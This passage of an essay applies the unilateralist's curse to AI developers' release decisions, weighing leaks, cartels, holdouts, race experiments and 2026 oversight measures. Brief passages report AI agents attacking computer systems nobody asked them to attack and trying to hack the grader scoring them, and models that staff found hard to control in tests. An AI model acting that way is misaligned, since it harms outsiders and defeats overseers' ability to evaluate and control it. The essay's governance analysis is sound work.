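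Ellsberg's wife asked why he was so sure that the senators were wrong. He answered that he couldn't be sure, but they hadn't read the documents, so he had to rely on his own judgment. This is a good reason to give their refusals less weight, especially since they seem to have refused partly because of institutional and political risk. But anyone with secret information can make the same argument, including a developer whose optimism depends on test results it hasn't shared.

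The wider public might well have voted in Ellsberg's favor. In a poll from late June 1971, after the first articles appeared, 58% of people who had heard about them thought the newspapers had done the right thing, and about 30% thought the opposite (republished in Gallup, 2021). Only 57% of adults had heard about the articles, so those who knew and approved made up about a third of adults.

The wording of the question mattered too. In a Harris survey reported in *The Polls* (1971), 70% agreed that newspapers shouldn't publish such documents if there was any doubt about national security, and 58% agreed that a democracy must tell people the truth about how the country got into the war. The government told the Supreme Court that publication could hinder peace negotiations and talks about prisoners of war. A voter who believed this could have agreed with both statements and still opposed the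 leak. The Court ruled six to three for the newspapers because the government had not proved enough to stop them from publishing. It did not decide whether Ellsberg had acted wisely.

These people could answer the pollsters only because the papers were already public. Ellsberg couldn't have asked them beforehand without revealing the secret. For cases like this, Bostrom and colleagues suggest another kind of imaginary vote. The person with the secret imagines that a group of outsiders knows it too, then asks whether most of them would want it released in the real world, where outsiders don't know it. This takes account of the people affected without telling them anything, but it depends on one person's guess about what millions would think. As with any decision rule, the person with the secret should choose the voters before guessing how they would vote, and should prefer people who would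 bear the consequences and have nothing to hide.

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, offers a test that doesn't require a vote. She regards leaking state secrets as a kind of vigilantism, because the leaker takes over a decision that belongs to public institutions. But she thinks a leak can be justified if the government is hiding serious wrongdoing or something else the public ought to know, and if the leaker tries lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and tries to limit the harm. Under similar guidelines for company employees, which TU Delft attributes to the business ethicist Richard De George, whistleblowing must concern serious harm to the public and come after an attempt to use internal procedures.

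Ellsberg's approaches to the senators fit fairly well with the requirement to try lawful routes. As for harm, Delmas says no evidence ever confirmed the government's fears for its troops and national security.

A leak of this kind, unlike a bold deployment, also leaves other people able to decide. Ellsberg gave Congress and the public information and left them to decide what to do about the war. An AI company employee who tells a regulator about a hidden danger does the same. A developer that carries out a pivotal act makes the decision for everyone, and so does an employee who leaks a dangerous model's weights, even if she thinks of herself as a whistleblower.

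### When a powerful group learns to cooperate

Deference can also help people cooperate in doing harm. The 2013 version of the founding paper describes mafia bosses in a cartel that any one of them could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if each boss leaves as soon as he thinks it best, whatever the others say. Bostrom and colleagues add that the bosses might sincerely believe they were serving the common good. They might then follow the principle of conformity, which would help keep the cartel together.

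AI developers share interests that the public doesn't. Suppose five developers each discover that a common training method is dangerous, and disclosing this would be worth +1 to the world. Each estimates the value of disclosure with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. If they cared only about the common good, obeying a majority vote would do little damage, since they would still disclose the danger 97% of the time. But disclosure would also cost them business. Suppose this lowers the value they place on it to −0.5 on average. At least one of them would then disclose the danger 84% of the time if each could act alone, but only 17% of the time if they all obeyed a majority vote.

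The vote overrides a member whose judgment is unusual, which is useful when the members differ only by honest error. When they share a bias, that member may be the only one to do what is best for everyone else.

An agreement among developers therefore deserves more trust if it limits their drastic steps than if it limits what they tell outsiders. Even an agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies, for instance by setting conditions no newcomer could meet. The developers could reduce these risks by publishing the terms, giving outsiders a vote and leaving every member free to report a danger to the authorities without asking the rest. None of these measures would weaken a promise not to deploy alone, because reporting a danger isn't a deployment.

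### When one holdout can sink an agreement

People can also misuse a norm against acting alone to defend a bad status quo. If change requires everyone's consent, those who benefit from the present arrangement can keep it by refusing. In the early years of the United Nations, the Soviet Union often used its Security Council veto to block countries from joining. More recently, Russia and China have vetoed resolutions on the war in Syria.

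The principle of conformity also discourages lone vetoes, though this is easy to forget. A developer that refuses to join a slowdown can say that it is only carrying on as before and that the others are proposing something drastic. A norm that prohibited only drastic steps taken alone would protect this developer.

Suppose a joint slowdown would be worth +1 to the world, but only if all five developers take part, since any developer left out would race ahead. If each joins whenever its estimate is positive, all five join only 42% of the time. To correct for the curse, each should defer to the group by joining unless its own estimate is below −1.13, which is the earlier threshold with its sign reversed. All five then join 92% of the time.

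A slowdown also has to last. The table assumes that the developers decide every quarter whether to continue, with new and independent errors each time, and that the slowdown ends when one of them leaves. In the last row, one developer considers only its own interests and would gain 2 units by staying out.

| How the five developers decide | Slowdown worth +1 begins | It is still in force after eight quarterly decisions | Slowdown worth −1 begins |
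|---|---|---|---|
| Each joins on any positive estimate | 42% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Each joins unless its estimate is below −1.13 | 92% | 51% | 5% |
| Four do so, and one follows its own interests | 15% | practically never | 0.01% |

Even five careful and well-meaning developers have only about a 50% chance of keeping a good slowdown going for two years, because between them they have forty chances to make a mistake. They could improve the odds by committing for longer periods, or by requiring much stronger evidence to leave than to stay. But either change would also make it harder to end a slowdown that turned out to be a mistake.

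The self-interested holdout is a bigger problem, and the other four developers can't solve it by being more careful. A penalty worth 2 units would cancel the holdout's private gain, and the slowdown would then have about a 79% chance of beginning, up from 15%. The four could also offer a payment of the same value, but then every developer would have a reason to threaten to stay out. If a slowdown by four developers would still do some good, the agreement shouldn't depend on the fifth.

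Developers therefore need to defer to a decision by most of the group or by an outside authority, rather than to a single holdout who prefers the status quo.

### Where the curse matters most

In a 2016 response to the founding paper, Armstrong accepted its mathematics but argued that society already manages the curse in many areas. He draws on an idea associated with the statesman Edmund Burke, that institutions and traditions contain collective wisdom about how to prevent familiar dangers. Institutions adapt to past problems whether or not one shares Burke's philosophy. Courts, markets, politics and universities make use of people's biases by setting those biases against one another.

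Starting a business is an example. Most people may think an entrepreneur's idea is worthless, and they will usually be right. In Armstrong's view, the curse is a fair warning that she will probably fail, but no reason to discourage entrepreneurs in general. Investors and customers will reject most of the bad ideas, and society keeps the good ones. This answers much of Hornbein's case. Many useful mavericks worked where somebody else could catch their mistakes, so their freedom to act alone did little harm.

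Those protections are weakest for tail risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and Armstrong expected future AI to fall into all three categories. Ten years later, it makes more sense to apply his test to particular steps than to AI as a whole.

A pivotal act fits all three descriptions. It could end in human extinction, nobody has attempted one, and its purpose is to change the world before governments or rivals can stop it. Better regulation of AI products would make little difference, because the developer would be acting outside the regulatory system.

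An ordinary release fits less well, because developers have released many models and learned from the results. If a company runs a model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model when something goes wrong, and Armstrong regards a new technology as low-risk when its maker or a regulator can quickly correct any problem. This helps only if somebody notices the problem before it does lasting damage. Publishing a powerful model's weights falls in between. It is a familiar step, but nobody can undo it, and experience with weaker models may not show what a stronger one makes possible.

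### When a developer may act alone

Given these objections, the case for deference is strong in some situations and almost nonexistent in others. A developer can tell which situation it faces by asking whether anyone could undo the step, how bad the worst realistic outcome would be, and whether the developer could persuade others before acting.

If others can undo a step and even its worst outcome is modest, the developer may take it even if most people disagree. Semmelweis's handwashing and most new products are steps of this kind. If nobody can undo the step but its worst outcome is limited, the developer should seriously try to persuade others, and may sometimes act if they refuse for bad reasons. If the step could cause an irreversible catastrophe, the developer shouldn't take it alone, even after failing to persuade anyone.

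| Step | Can others undo it? | Worst realistic outcome | Could the actor persuade others first? | May it act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying handwashing in a hospital | Yes | Small | Yes, with results | Yes |
| Leaking the Pentagon Papers | No | Serious but limited | Ellsberg tried | Perhaps, after trying |
| Releasing a model it can withdraw | Mostly | Depends on the model | Yes, with test results | Only if the harm would be limited |
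| Publishing a very powerful model's weights | No | Possibly catastrophic | Yes, with outside testing | No |
| Carrying out a pivotal act | No | Extinction | Only by giving up secrecy | No |

Persuading others means showing them the evidence, as Ellsberg offered to do, not just announcing a conclusion. If people who have seen all the evidence and have no stake in the result still object, their objection is a strong sign of a mistake. It is a much weaker sign if they refused to look or had something to lose. A developer that won't let any outsider examine its evidence can't claim that it tried to persuade others and failed.

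Delmas allows a whistleblower to skip lawful routes that would be useless, and developers will be tempted to claim the same exception. But they also have to estimate whether persuasion would be useless. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding that nobody will listen, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will make that mistake. Trying to persuade people gives better evidence than predicting how they will respond, and it often takes little effort. Ellsberg began copying the papers in October 1969 and turned to a reporter only in the spring of 1971.

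Defenders of the pivotal act will answer that waiting could also end in an irreversible catastrophe. If so, the first two questions don't favour either choice, and the decision depends on the third. A developer that expects everyone to die unless somebody acts has strong reason to show others its evidence, and they have strong reason to consider it. If they still disagree after seeing it, the developer's pessimism about waiting may well be mistaken. But it may also be right, and then this rule would forbid the one step that could have saved everybody. People who accept the rule accept that risk because they judge that a lone developer is more likely to be mistaken about such a step than to be the only one who is right.

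## Release decisions by AI developers and the checks on them

No AI developer is known to have carried out a pivotal act. But developers regularly decide whether to sell access to a new model, publish its weights or use it inside the company, and these decisions can affect people who had no say in them. Such decisions meet some conditions of the unilateralist's curse better than they meet others.

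More than one company can act. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents that developers use internally, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

A developer's AI systems can also harm outsiders. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), describes an incident earlier that year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the grader evaluating their work. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic.

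Outsiders have had little power to block releases, although in June 2026 the US government made one company withdraw two models. Informed people also disagree about how dangerous the models are. Of the conditions for the unilateralist's curse, real developers are least likely to meet the one that all of them care only about the common good.

### Staged release, open weights and internal use

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users, watches what happens, and then decides whether to release it to more. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

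A staged release gives the developer a second estimate of the release's value. Suppose each of the five developers in the earlier model begins a first stage if its estimate is positive. It then gets a new estimate, with an independent error of the same size, and continues only if the average of the two is positive. If the step is worth −1, at least one developer still begins it 57.8% of the time, but at least one completes it only 23% of the time. The second estimate helps only if the first stage can reveal the danger. A few weeks of use by trusted customers may reveal little about what criminals would do with the model.

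According to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, and after that export controls can help only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

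Publishing a model also increases the number of people who can act. With five developers, there is a 0.7% chance that at least one wrongly takes a step worth −3. If 1,000 people have copies of a model that lets them take the same step, the chance rises to 74%, assuming that they all mean well and that their errors are independent and of the usual size.

Unreleased models can still cause harm, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Some people now propose keeping the most powerful models inside the company, which looks like the cautious choice. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

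Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that misaligned models are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use within the company than through outside use. Staff may give a model access to the company's code, computers and research, including the research that produces the next model. Internal use can therefore be a drastic step in itself, and outsiders may not know that the company has taken it. Rivals, journalists and regulators can at least see a public release and object to it.

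### How far informed estimates differ

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much two well-informed organisations can disagree about the same models. Anthropic argued in its February report that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) judged in a May review that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of a different risk, that of misaligned models causing harm in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". The online analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also describes a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that help prevent misuse. The gap went unnoticed for eleven months, during which Anthropic was wrong about its own safeguards, apparently unintentionally. Because of the gap, the company revised its rating of the risk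 from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's view of the new misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of their training or the safeguards around them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

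In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

So METR and Anthropic largely agree on the level of risk but disagree about how well anyone knows it. That second disagreement matters because the unilateralist's curse depends on the size of the errors in the estimates. Two organisations can both say "low" while one of them thinks the true figure could easily be much higher. And if the risk has been low mainly because the models were weak, that record will stop being reassuring as the models improve.

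METR's agreement is also less independent than it would ideally be. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR would probably have missed anything Anthropic overlooked. METR saw much more for the November work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Sharing evidence, as the founding paper recommends, did not resolve the uncertainty in this case.

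Opinions also differ inside the companies. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released, because in tests those models have been difficult or impossible to control. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

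These reports don't show how common each view is, because worried people have more reason than others to talk to a journalist, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. But colleagues with access to much of the same evidence do disagree, and a company's decision may depend on which of them happens to be in charge.

### Honest error or a race

A developer that acts under the unilateralist's curse believes the step is good for the world, while a developer in a race may take a step it believes is bad because holding back would leave the reward to a rival. Both the curse and races lead to too many drastic steps, so we can't tell them apart by counting the steps.

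Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied racing in a setting with almost no room for honest error. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 units while Safe earned 1, and against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 while Safe earned 0.6. Each game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine.

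Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see their own accumulated risk.

The next table shows a player's average payoff in a nine-round game in which each player makes the same choice every time. These averages follow from the rules and aren't experimental results.

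| What the two players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, a player earns more by playing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice. Two players who know the risk exactly could therefore both settle on Unsafe and earn less than half of what they would have earned if both had played Safe.

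Fernández Domingos and Han, who analysed the choices of 338 participants, had predicted that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The two higher-risk groups behaved almost identically, and many participants chose Unsafe even at 90%.

The findings that give the paper its title come from later, exploratory analysis. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one. For a player who had just played Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were ahead tended to play Unsafe less, but this result was weaker. If both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. That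 effect was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant in a similar version that left out the player's first-round choice. If the player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the effect disappeared or reversed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky moves than that falling behind makes them reckless.

The experiment is also only indirect evidence about AI developers. As Fernández Domingos and Han point out, the risk in their game fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would fall on everyone. All the groups faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. It does show that people in a race will choose a danger even when they know how large it is.

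Many critics think this describes the AI industry better than honest error does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" and that a handful of companies racing for customers and investment is a recipe for the worst outcomes. Karpf was responding to Amodei's call for a slower pace, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

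Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. Because Amodei has called for a slowdown, this pace is hard to explain as an honest error. It looks more like a race in which each company would prefer everyone to slow down but none will do so alone.

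Incentives don't explain everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints Amodei's list of choices that cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model and aggressively filtering biology questions. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, accepts that these choices were expensive but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. The models that alarm staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also haven't been released so far. And no company would have chosen to leave a hole in its filters for eleven months.

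The most direct evidence of whether a company's decision-makers made an honest mistake or were racing would be what they wrote about the risk before the release. If they made an honest mistake, their private estimates should have favoured the release. If they were racing, the records might show that they thought it too dangerous, or that nobody asked whether it was. Embedded evaluators could look for such records without publishing them.

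The timing of releases would also help distinguish well-meaning developers from racing ones. A well-meaning developer that understands the curse should become more cautious on learning that equally capable rivals have held back. A racing developer might see their restraint as a chance to get ahead, and would be most likely to hurry just after a rival's release or just before raising money. Researchers could compare a developer's release dates and the length of its safety testing with the dates of rivals' releases and its own fundraising. A single rushed release at such a time would prove little, because rivals may finish similar models at about the same time for technical reasons.

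A third kind of evidence is how a developer responds to new information and to penalties. New information about the danger should change the mind of a developer that was honestly wrong. A fine for unsafe releases wouldn't change the danger, so it should matter mainly to a developer that is pursuing its own interests.

Both explanations can be true, because people who stand to gain from a release may sincerely come to believe that it is safe. Consistent with this, METR was less reassured than Anthropic in its reviews of May, October and November, whereas random errors should sometimes have left METR more reassured. Three reviews by one organisation can't establish a bias, and METR may itself lean towards caution. But if developers' estimates follow their interests, sharing evidence among developers won't be enough, because they all share the bias, and somebody without a stake has to be able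 to block a release.

### Whether the checks bind the most optimistic developer

A check protects against the curse only if it can stop whichever developer is keenest to go ahead. Suppose the five developers need approval from a regulator that is no more accurate than they are, and whose error is independent of theirs. A harmful step worth −1 then goes ahead 9% of the time instead of 57.8%, while a beneficial step worth +1 still goes ahead 84% of the time. If one developer, chosen at random, is exempt, the chance that the harmful step goes ahead rises to 23%. If any developer may ignore a refusal, that chance returns to 57.8%.

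By this standard, most of the checks introduced or proposed in 2026 are weak. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework that would let the government examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order created the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. A developer confident that its model is safe could decline to take part.

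In practice the government could do more than make voluntary requests. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a directive to halt foreign use of both. Anthropic had to withdraw them, and they didn't return until July 1. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, since a company that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days will think carefully before refusing a voluntary request.

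The June directive is the clearest case in 2026 of an outsider overruling a developer's judgment about its own models. But it came after the models were in use, applied to only one company, and gave other companies no rule for predicting what the government would forbid. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the administration's approach relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. By October the government hadn't published the framework, and Conner lists basic questions that remained open, such as which models it covers and who may see it.

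A government with this much discretion can also make the opposite mistake and block a useful release, as a single actor can in the spoiler case. Outsiders who can't see its evidence can't tell which mistake it is making. Its powers also don't reach a developer that works entirely in another country.

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that polices itself relies on its own judgment, which the curse makes unreliable.

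Embedded evaluators are more promising because they can see a developer's evidence directly. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can remove confidential details from their reports but can't veto them, whereas it could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

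The first results included METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

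None of these evaluators can block a release, but they can still help if developers listen. Suppose an evaluator as accurate as one developer publishes its estimate, and each of the five developers gives that estimate the same weight as its own. A step worth −1 then goes ahead 24% of the time, down from 57.8%. This improvement depends on the most optimistic developer being willing to listen to a less optimistic evaluator.

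Two international efforts are weaker still. In November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. The second effort, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks, is still only a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Britain will pursue it while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

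| Check | Who sees the evidence | Who can refuse a release | Does it bind the most optimistic developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release framework | The US government | Nobody, on paper | Only through the threat of other powers |
| June directive to Anthropic | The US government | The US government | Yes, but only one company, and after release |
| White House accord | The companies and their auditors | The companies themselves | No |
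| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators, and the public in part | The companies themselves | No, unless it chooses to listen |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | The companies themselves | No |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet decided | Not yet decided | Not yet |

Of these checks, only the government's can block a release, and nobody outside the government can fully see the rules it applies. Evaluators publish at least some of their reasons but have no power to act on them. A law could let a regulator stop a release based on the evaluators' findings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would require embedded evaluators, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

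Much would then depend on how easily the regulator could refuse a release. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress became public. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, complained that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company could have handled this better. If a regulator must prove that a catastrophe is likely before it can act, it cannot stop a release when the evidence is unclear, which is when the most optimistic developer is most likely to be wrong.

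### Promising to hold back alone

Without a binding check, the remaining protection is developers' own promises to hold back a release. A company that promises to do so regardless of what its rivals do is still restrained by that promise when the others are reckless. A promise that depends on rivals also holding back lapses once one of them releases, so the most optimistic developer in effect decides for every company that made such a promise.

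Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle growing risks. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's complaint that the third version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Calvin adds that a separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

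Amodei's September plan also separates steps a company can take alone from steps that depend on others. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but common limits on the pace of development require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. In November he described further voluntary steps but called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The spokesperson Mills quoted likewise said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

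These are statements of intent, and they leave the company to judge when the condition has been met. A developer that is too optimistic about its models will also be too slow to conclude that it should stop. A rule fixed in advance, such as "we won't deploy a model that passes this test for dangerous abilities until outsiders have approved the safeguards", depends much less on how optimistic the company is at the time. It also reduces flexibility, which is valuable if the test turns out to measure the wrong thing. Such a rule can also be hard to apply, since METR and Anthropic could both study the same models and still be unsure whether those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

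Anthropic also asks its models, in a January 2026 constitution that it uses in training, to give top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. That may discourage a model from taking drastic action on its own judgment, but it doesn't restrain the company.

The usual argument against holding back alone is that it achieves little. Amodei writes that if a careful company doesn't build the technology, either the world loses the benefits or authoritarian powers end up with the technology. After the White House accord, someone at Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The remark is on Calvin's list, and Amodei also conceded that it could have been handled better. The earlier arithmetic partly supports the argument, since if one of five naive developers abstains, the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%.

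But that figure assumes that the other four companies learn nothing from the one that stopped. Suppose it stops because its own estimate is negative, publishes that estimate, and persuades each of the others to give it the same weight as their own. The chance that one of them takes the step then falls to about 11%. Merely stopping removes one actor out of five, but also showing why may change the minds of the others if they are honestly mistaken. If they are racing, they may ignore the evidence and may even be encouraged by the company's absence.

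Modest evidence suggests that restraint can spread. In the race experiment, players were more likely to switch to Safe when their rival had just played Safe, although this doesn't prove that one choice caused the other. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and tell the companies they turned down, those companies soon take more interest in that practice, though he has an obvious stake in believing this. Embedded evaluators are a more public example. Anthropic committed to them on its own in September, the White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI announced its own in November. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead of several months, so companies may copy the first and not the second.

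A pause by a single developer is most useful when that developer is well ahead. If nobody else can yet take the step, holding back prevents it until a rival catches up, and the developer can use that time to study its model and share what it finds. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that is not ahead gains no such time, and its pause helps mainly by persuading others to pause too.

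Persuasion requires evidence, though, and the evidence that a model is dangerous may also reveal how to build one. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions. An outside evaluator could reduce the problem by telling several developers its conclusions without explaining how the model works. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to warn one company that the other found good reason to hold back a similar model. This would require both companies to let METR pass on the warning, but they would not have to trust each other's word.
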